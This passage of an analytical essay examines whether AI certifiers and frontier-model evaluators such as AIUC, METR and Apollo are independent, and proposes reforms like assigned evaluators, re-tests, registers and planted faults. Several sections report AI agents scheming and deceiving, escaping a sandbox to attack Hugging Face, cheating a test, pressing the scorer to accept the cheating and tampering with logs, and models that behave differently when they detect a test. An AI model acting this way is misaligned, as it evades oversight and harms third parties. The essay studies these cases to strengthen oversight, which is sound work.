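| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who tests the AI's behaviour | The company, under its own procedures | AIUC |
| Help with repairs | Certification body may not recommend specific solutions | AIUC helps the client close gaps |
| Repeat checks | Surveillance audit every year, full audit every three years | Technical tests at least every three months, full audit every year |
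| Who chooses the auditor | The client | The client |

Certification normally takes four to eight weeks. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes four steps. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards, then work with the client to close them. Next, AIUC runs its technical tests. Finally, an accredited auditor, such as Schellman, reviews the evidence and decides whether the client meets the standard.

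AIUC therefore helps repair a system that it then tests. ISO 42006 would not allow a certification body to do this. Schellman says it only assesses and gives no advice, which is a safeguard for its part of the work. But its chief executive argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. That concern also applies to AIUC's tests if its staff helped design the safeguards.

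The accounts differ on who makes the final decision about a certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue it. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, writes in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* that the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Fin, a certified maker of customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that only AIUC can issue it. Perhaps the auditor judges whether the client meets the standard and AIUC then acts on that judgement.

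An auditor in this scheme depends on the client for its contract and on AIUC for its accreditation. AIUC could withdraw accreditation from lenient auditors, much as the PCAOB can revoke an accounting firm's registration. But AIUC's business grows with the number of certificates, while the PCAOB does not earn money when a company gets a clean opinion. Accreditation bodies for ISO standards also charge fees, but they do not issue the certificates themselves.

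### What counts as failing an agent

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own AI products had passed after more than 900 tests. Neither company says how many tests the AI failed, or how many failures the standard allows. Limebear writes that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category, so a buyer who obtains the full report may learn more than the public.

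A large number of tests is impressive only alongside the results, and even a perfect pass rate leaves some uncertainty. ElevenLabs' tests average about 417 per category. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 417 could still have a true failure rate of about 0.7%. If it faced 10,000 similar attacks in a month, it might fail 72 times. Real attackers can also study an agent and invent new methods, and past tests can't put a limit on the failure rate for those.

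Clients can fix the problems that tests reveal before the final audit. Sensiba says that vulnerabilities found by testers are corrected before certification. This remediation may make the agent much safer, depending on the repair. A developer can change an agent so that it resists a whole type of attack, or merely block the particular wording that a tester used. Distinguishing between these repairs requires new tests rather than a repeat of the old ones.

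Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone, without tests, can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the client decides what counts as one and which one to submit. A company with a safe agent and an unsafe one can apply for certification of only the safe one.

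Fast certification would be a warning sign under ISO 9001, but it is harder to interpret for AI agents. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified an agent built on ElevenLabs' platform in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. Limebear attributes this speed to the platform, saying its customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. This is plausible, since a platform's safeguards can protect every agent that runs on it. But one mistake in assessing the platform could then lead to false passes for many of its customers.

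Several clients help shape the AIUC-1 standard. ElevenLabs contributes to its requirements for voice agents, and KPMG joined a consortium of more than 250 security leaders that advises on it. Companies that build agents know where those agents go wrong, so excluding the companies would probably make the standard worse. But if they keep difficult requirements out, an honest auditor can pass everyone, as in Lizzeri's model.

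### Whether insurance makes AIUC careful

AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that this gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if a certified agent caused harm. Zeltser is more worried about the arrangement and compares it to bond issuers paying their rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

The founders' argument depends on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying an unsafe agent with a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss. If AIUC had to cover that loss, its expected cost would be $100,000, so it would do better to refuse the certificate unless it could charge a premium high enough to make up the difference. If another insurer covered the loss and paid AIUC a $10,000 commission, AIUC would gain $60,000 by passing the agent.

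An outside insurer that had to pay the claims would have the strongest financial reason to want strict tests. It could demand the raw results, or stop insuring certified agents if claims were too high. But it would learn from claims only after something had gone wrong, and its figures would leave out uninsured agents.

### The pairing with SOC 2

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint service on 19 October 2026. The service combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification of its agents. It has no record yet because it is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

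Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2 could improve on AIUC-1 alone, because SOC 2 auditors are subject to peer review and their fuller reports show readers some of the failures. The Delve allegations suggest that these benefits depend heavily on someone carrying out the tests. The client also still chooses and pays the accounting firm.

The most useful new feature may be the quarterly retest. An agent can pass in January and fail in April because its developer changed it, or because AIUC added a new kind of attack. Suppose that 50 certified agents each go through three retests in a year, with a 5% chance of failing each time. AIUC should then see seven or eight failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,200. If AIUC published the results from before any repairs, buyers would soon know whether certified agents ever fail. A year without failures could mean either that the agents were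 robust or that the tests were too easy. The retests are also not independent, because AIUC is checking agents that it has already approved.

### Who decides what the public sees

Companies publicise the certificates they earn but have no reason to mention attempts they abandoned. A law requiring publication does not entirely solve this problem. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and to post a summary of the results. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and the employer is usually the first to decide whether it does.

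Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited. Sixty of the tools select men and women at similar rates, and 40 do not. Half of the employers with good results post them, but only a tenth of those with bad results do, because the rest stop using the tool or decide that the law does not cover it. The public sees 30 good results and 4 bad ones, so the share of good results appears to be 88% when it is really 60%, even if every auditor was honest and every calculation correct. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool is exempt.

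The law on such audits requires employers to measure and publish the differences between groups in a hiring tool's results. It sets no maximum, so an employer can comply even if the differences are very large. Manimbo and Sigman nevertheless describe the audits as a way to demonstrate that a hiring tool is free of bias. The auditor does not pass or fail the tool, but an employer that dislikes the figures can still hire a different auditor the next year.

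The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives the largest online platforms less control over what the public sees of their audits. Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, although it may remove confidential material. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each legal obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative.

The platform chooses its auditor, so the client-pays account would predict leniency here too. Negative opinions would not disprove that account, because even a lenient auditor can have a low pass rate when there are many obligations to check. Suppose that 40 obligations apply to a platform and that it has a 3% chance of breaking each one. An auditor who caught every violation would give about 70% of such platforms a negative opinion. An auditor who overlooked half of the violations would still give one to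 about 45%.

The platform also has less to lose from a negative opinion than a company that needs a certificate to win a contract, because it can keep operating afterward. It also cannot avoid the result by withdrawing its application. These differences make negative opinions more likely, even though the auditor is no less dependent on the client.

The published conclusions make it easier to check the auditors, because the European Commission can investigate the same platforms under the same law. If it finds that a platform broke an obligation during a period for which the auditor reported compliance, anyone can compare the two findings. Nobody can do this with an ISO 42001 certificate, which has no separate conclusion for each requirement.

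## The record of outside evaluations of frontier AI models

An outside evaluator of a frontier AI model usually needs the developer's cooperation, whereas the European Commission can investigate a large platform without the platform's consent. Anyone can test a model already on sale, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or the internal evidence behind its safety claims. The developer can therefore influence an evaluation even when it isn't paying for it.

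### How an evaluation is arranged

In 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's abilities, and let METR interview a staff member. METR could also run the model remotely for 10 business days and read its written reasoning. METR then drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its testing. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms (METR, 2026) and was not paid for the work.

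METR relied mainly on Anthropic's information and ran only a few tests of its own. Financial auditors also rely on their clients' records, but they can ask a bank to confirm a balance. Few outsiders could confirm anything about an unreleased model.

The terms of an evaluation can vary a lot within a few months, even for one evaluator. The table compares this evaluation with three others from 2026. The first is an inquiry into a hacking incident at OpenAI. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's account of the inquiry's terms. The second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's argument that misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) posed little risk of catastrophe. The third,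 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development.

| Exercise | What METR could use | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Six days on OpenAI's premises | OpenAI could redact, but METR noted any important redaction |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's information and 10 business days' use of the model | Anthropic could edit, but METR approved the final text |
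| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Research speed, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

Anthropic's right to veto the October review matters even though the company didn't use it. METR's reports state what the evaluated company removed, but a vetoed report would never appear, and neither would that statement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with AI labs among the things METR may keep confidential, so outsiders might never learn that an evaluation had taken place. Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms to be different in future.

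Developers have good reasons to check a report before publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. But redaction can leave readers with conclusions and little of the supporting evidence. In November, METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

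Nobody else can check a verdict if the evidence for it is secret. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model can also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game such tests.

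### Three ways to fund an evaluator

METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute handle conflicts of interest over payment differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive people, among other things, sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR describes its own on its website.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
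|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the work | Donors, with free computing from developers | Generally the party that commissions it, at market rates | British government |
| Main financial safeguard | No money from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees | Fee never depends on the result, and no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates | Public funding |
| What it still needs from developers | Access, information and computing credits | Access, information and fees | Access and information |

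Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It bans fees that depend on the result, which would have ruled out the arrangement reporters found among European notified bodies, where the fee varied with whether the hip implant passed. But the ban does not stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next time, which was the main source of pressure in DeAngelo's account of auditing. Apollo also excludes any employee with a financial interest in the company under evaluation.

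In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such donations made up less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as an example. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

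That access is worth a lot of money. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used METR's computing credits for three weeks before anyone noticed. METR said this was because it normally uses a lot of computing. The theft averaged $200,000 a week, which gives some idea of what METR might have to raise from donors if developers stopped supplying credits.

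Evaluators can also depend on developers for future jobs. Barnes wrote that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs and has to compete with the labs' pay. Staff who may want to work for a developer later have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if their organization takes no money from it.

Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one would hurt an evaluator more than losing a client would hurt one of DeAngelo's large auditors. METR names only five companies as past partners in its risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Losing access to one would remove a large part of what it can study. METR's donors may provide some of the discipline that an auditor's other clients would, since they presumably want honest assessments and could stop giving if METR seemed lenient.

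The UK institute is funded by the government rather than by fees, but it is not a regulator, so it too depends on companies for access. It also helps fund METR, so agreement between the two about a model is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two wholly separate evaluators.

### What the evaluators concluded

The clearest unfavourable verdict came from Apollo in 2025. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it either inside or outside the company, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it. Anthropic did not release that version. It had noticed similar behaviour itself, kept working on the model, and expected the final version to behave no worse than other recent models.

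This case is the best candidate for an outside verdict that changed a release, but Anthropic already knew about the problem, so Apollo may not have caused the change. The case also resembles remediation, except that no outside body had to approve the fix. Anthropic's confidence in the fix came from its own tests of later versions.

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's verdicts have been favourable overall but often critical of the evidence.

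In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

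The following month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated had completed. Tests like these can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails enough of them, so METR could not put an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

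In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

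This resembles client selection more than remediation. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the verdict provides little evidence about the developer's precautions and may not hold for a more capable model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An evaluator who honestly applies a company's own threshold can still pass the company too easily if the threshold is undemanding, as in Lizzeri's model.

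Neither METR's May review nor its June summary mentions a delayed release, and the May review could not have caused one because Opus 4.6 was already out. METR's reviews did lead to some changes to written documents. In May, METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions to the report, and it advised readers to use the original. Certification bodies almost never publish the findings they made before a client's corrections. METR also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found the evidence generally clear but thought further analysis would improve it in places.

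### Whether this is a perfect pass rate

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews from May, October and November 2026, an agreement rate of 100%. But it found the evidence inadequate in May and October, and in November it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, so the share of reviews without a serious objection was zero.

Three agreements would be weak evidence of leniency even without the objections. An evaluator that disagreed with 63% of the claims it reviewed would agree three times in a row about 5% of the time. The verdicts are also not independent, because one organisation reached all three about closely related models from one company.

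The criticism is evidence that METR looked for faults and was willing to publish them. A lenient auditor in Gujarat had no reason to write that a factory's records were inadequate. But an evaluator can also protect its reputation and its access by criticising an argument while accepting the conclusion. The verdicts alone cannot show whether METR would have published a finding that the risk was unacceptably high.

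METR's disagreement with Anthropic over one figure shows what an evaluator with private access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

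A result just inside a limit deserves a closer look, as the bunched pollution readings in Gujarat did. A single estimate cannot show bunching, though, and 1.97 may have been calculated honestly. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would probably matter little to safety, but 2.03 would put a company over the stated limit.

So few reports exist that unpublished evaluations could easily change the record. If Anthropic had vetoed one unfavourable METR review, the true agreement rate would be three out of four instead of three out of three. There is no sign that it did, but a company that wanted to improve its record would need to suppress very few reports.

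Evaluations that nobody commissions may be a bigger gap. The model mainly responsible for the OpenAI incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An evaluation done only before a release would never have covered it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did look at AI agents inside companies, but METR described the exercise as a pilot, and its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, months before the incident in July.

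### An investigation that ran on the company's credits

In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

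Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating agents' behavior. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel to share information. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

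The three investigators could not have read everything themselves. Even if all of them had worked on all six days, each would have had to cover about 67 agents a day. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits come to roughly $330 of computing per agent.

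Using the company's model to examine its agents creates a technical risk as well as a financial one. If related models behave similarly, one might miss or understate another's misconduct. Nothing suggests this happened here, but rerunning part of the analysis with another company's model would be a useful check.

The report was unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that free credits did not make the evaluator lenient. But the case is an easy test of independence, because OpenAI had already admitted that its agents carried out the attack. An evaluator would face more pressure if it discovered something that the company wanted to hide.

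In response to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that officials get after a plane crash. Platformer notes in OpenAI's defence that no law required the company to publish so much detail, and describes the outsiders' access as voluntary. Both points are fair, since the investigation told the public far more than it would otherwise have known, but OpenAI could have declined to hold one.

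### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

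Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what information was shared and what the rules allowed. A developer has to protect secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to an evaluator. But whichever account is true, other employees may become more cautious because they have seen that contact with an evaluator can feature in a dispute that ends in dismissal. METR would then learn less from the people who know most, and might not notice what was missing. Clear written rules on what staff may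 tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

### Whether donors and friendships compromise evaluators

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether evaluators funded by charities are independent. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, and mapped connections between AI companies, their investors, the evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. By his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

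One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who was previously a policy adviser at OpenAI and ran an AI programme at a charity that funds this field. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were oil or tobacco firms and their investors' charities funded the inspectors. He also uses a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

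Gyges (2026) made a harsher case in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argues that free computing credits are a form of payment, and traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

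In its defence, METR can point to its refusal of company money, its disclosures and its published criticism of Anthropic. Staff move between AI companies and evaluators partly because few people understand frontier models without having worked on them or alongside people who do. Anthropic accepts that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its chief executive has also promised that the company will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In the same article, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards doubts that this will be so simple, and predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question".

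Bak-Coleman expects some people to reply that investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. This is a reasonable point about legitimacy, because even an honest evaluator can fail to persuade people who distrust its donors.

Bak-Coleman's map shows connections, but it does not show that they changed any verdict, and it is unclear which way they would bias one. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer favourable reports, but many of these charities give money because they fear that AI could be catastrophic, and they might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank" claims, so he presumably sees a risk of exaggeration too. Researchers could test whether the ties matter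 by giving the same evidence to evaluators with and without them and comparing the conclusions, but too few evaluators currently see the private evidence to make this possible.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can also improve their public record without influencing any evaluator, by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models based on votes from visitors to its website, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The researchers found that a few large companies had privately tested several versions of a model before a release and could choose which scores to make public, which they argued gave those companies an unfair advantage.

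Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each rating about 10 points up or down (a standard deviation of 10). If the company publishes only the highest rating, that score will be about 15 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest and every rating is calculated correctly. This is a form of opinion shopping in which the company submits many products to one examiner instead of one product to many examiners.

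The ranking's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that any developer could submit as many versions as it wished and that testing before release helps developers learn which version people prefer. If the ten versions really differ in quality, choosing the best one gives users a better model, and its higher score is partly deserved.

If the operators discard the private results and rate the released model only on votes cast after its release, the 15-point advantage from luck should disappear on average, while any real improvement should remain. Readers would also need to know how many versions the company had tested. Otherwise they can't distinguish a developer that withdrew nine poor results and published one good one from a developer that did well on its only attempt.

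## Ways to keep frontier AI evaluations from passing everyone

Counting a developer's attempts would make a leaderboard more trustworthy, but safety evaluations can also mislead in ways that counting wouldn't fix. Other industries have tried several remedies for lenient auditing, but their auditors usually had many clients and a clear standard to check them against. Frontier AI has about six large developers and no agreed standard, so most of these remedies need adapting.

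### Assigned evaluators and pooled fees

A developer cannot shop for a lenient evaluator if someone else makes the choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and finance the system with an industry fee. There is better evidence for assigning auditors than for most remedies, because it was part of the successful Gujarat reform, though it might achieve less without the reform's other three parts.

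The proposed fee is optional, so a developer that expected a bad verdict could stay out of the scheme. The scheme might then pass nearly everyone, because most of the developers that joined would already expect to pass. To prevent this, customers or lawmakers would have to penalize developers that stay out.

Assigning auditors at random also requires several qualified candidates. Suppose four organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but two are ruled out by their ties to the developer. If the developer may reject one of the remaining two, it has in effect chosen the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting and consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise. A clearinghouse could then assign a lead auditor at random and let it recruit specialists. The lead would probably have to serve for several years, since learning a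 developer's systems takes time.

Pooled fees are a separate reform, although proposals often combine the two. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends that an independent nonprofit run the pooled fund, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. The AI Safety Fund started this way, run independently by the Meridian Institute. The sums would be modest. If six developers each had a $5 million audit every year, the fund would need $30 million a year, or $36 million with a fifth added for back-checks.

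A pooled fund would change little if developers still picked their own evaluators, because an evaluator that gave an unfavorable verdict could still lose the next job. The fund would also be vulnerable if two or three large developers supplied most of its money and could stop paying, a problem that a compulsory levy would avoid.

### Re-testing a sample of claims

Back-checks require specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's individual safety claims and publish the results. A second team could then re-test a random sample of the claims that the first evaluator accepted.

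If a fraction f of the accepted claims are false, the chance that n random re-tests include at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of claims are false, re-testing 29 claims chosen at random gives a 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false claim. The number of re-tests needed for the same chance rises quickly as false claims become rarer.

| Share of accepted claims that are false | Re-tests needed for a 95% chance of including one |
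|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

Sampling whole audits would not work because there are too few of them. Six developers audited once a year produce six verdicts. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being false, a regulator that repeated all six audits would have only a 47% chance of finding a false one. A 95% chance would require 29 audits, which would take almost five years, and by then the early ones would concern obsolete models.

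A single audit may contain dozens of claims, so the second team can re-test a random sample of them. If a report accepts 60 claims and 6 are false, 23 re-tests are enough for a 95% chance of including a false one. The team would need 29 if it could draw the same claim twice.

Random sampling is much worse at finding a single important error. If only one of the 60 claims is false, a random sample of 23 will include it 38% of the time. The second team should re-test every claim that the overall verdict depends on and sample the rest.

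Re-tests can also miss errors. If 10% of claims are false and the second team recognises a false claim only half the time, it needs 59 re-tests instead of 29 to be 95% sure of catching one. Both teams may also make the same mistake, because some models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this behaviour among the reasons that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. Where possible, a re-test should use a different method, such as examining records of the model's ordinary use.

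The result would be good for detecting leniency but poor for ranking evaluators. If a team found 3 false claims among 29, the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. An overseer would have to combine several years of results to fairly call one evaluator more accurate than another.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat, where auditors knew about them and the least accurate were paid less. No frontier evaluator faces a similar arrangement. For back-checks to work on frontier models, the developer would have to preserve the model version and logs that the first evaluator used, since *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

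### Planted faults

An overseer could also give evaluators a model with a known fault and see whether they find it, much as GAO tested Energy Star with bogus products. Researchers could do this without a developer's help by taking a model that anyone can download, training it to sabotage code when given a particular phrase, and sending copies to several evaluators. Giving every evaluator the same faults would allow a fair comparison, as in the *BMJ*'s trial of peer reviewers. An evaluator that caught all ten planted faults could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. Catching 29 out of 29 would lower that limit to about 10%.

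These results would be better evidence of an evaluator's skill than of its independence. An evaluator loses no access or income by reporting a fault in a model that researchers built for the test. To find out whether the evaluator would report a fault in a valuable client's model, a developer would have to plant one in a real evaluation, perhaps by altering a log with an overseer's knowledge. The overseer would then need to reveal the planted fault before anyone used the log to decide whether to release the model.

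Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults nobody has thought of. But missing an obvious one would be strong evidence against an evaluator, so planted faults are probably more useful for excluding bad evaluators than for endorsing good ones.

### Recording evaluations that end early

A developer and an evaluator could register each evaluation before it begins, with its scope and expected publication date. Readers would then see when a developer had withdrawn from an evaluation, vetoed a report or replaced the evaluator.

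Suppose the register lists 12 evaluations, but only 10 reports are published, all of them favourable. Readers who saw only the reports would find that 100% were favourable, while readers who also had the register would know that the true share could be as low as 83%.

Registration needs no new science and reveals few secrets. If the existence of an unreleased model is confidential, its entry could stay sealed for six months or until release. For incomplete evaluations, *Frontier AI Auditing* usefully recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can under their own standards.

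The main objection to a register is that publishing rejections can push sellers towards lenient certifiers, as in Farhi and colleagues' model. A developer might likewise avoid a strict evaluator for fear of an embarrassing public withdrawal. A register would therefore work better if evaluators were also assigned, so that developers could not choose an easier one at the start.

### What an assurance level adds

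A favourable verdict after three weeks of remote testing is weaker evidence than the same verdict after a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | Estimated cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps, while taking company statements largely on trust | $300,000–$600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
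| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence and cherry-picked test results in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods and varied sources of revenue |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million a year | Payment from someone other than the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million a year | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |

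The proposal treats AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but gives early 2027 as a guess for when AAL-3 might become possible if investment began soon.

The levels matter because a pass is stronger evidence after a deeper audit. Suppose half of all developers have sound safety practices, and every sound developer passes. If a short audit catches 30% of the unsound ones, a pass raises the probability that a developer is sound from 50% to 59%. If a deeper audit catches 90%, a pass raises it to 91%.

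An assurance level measures how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is. A company could advertise an "AAL-2 audit" even if the result was poor, and many readers would mistake the number for a safety grade. Evaluators would need to grade their findings separately, for example by marking each claim as confirmed, inadequately supported or false. METR already makes similar distinctions in the prose of its reviews.

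Evaluators would also have to publish their findings from before the developer made corrections. All four of the proposal's example conclusions are favourable. The paper explains that it often uses favourable examples because companies can fix problems before the auditor publishes. Readers can recognise such fixes only if they see the original findings. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, sellers prefer simple pass/fail tests, so graded findings may not spread unless buyers or lawmakers demand them.

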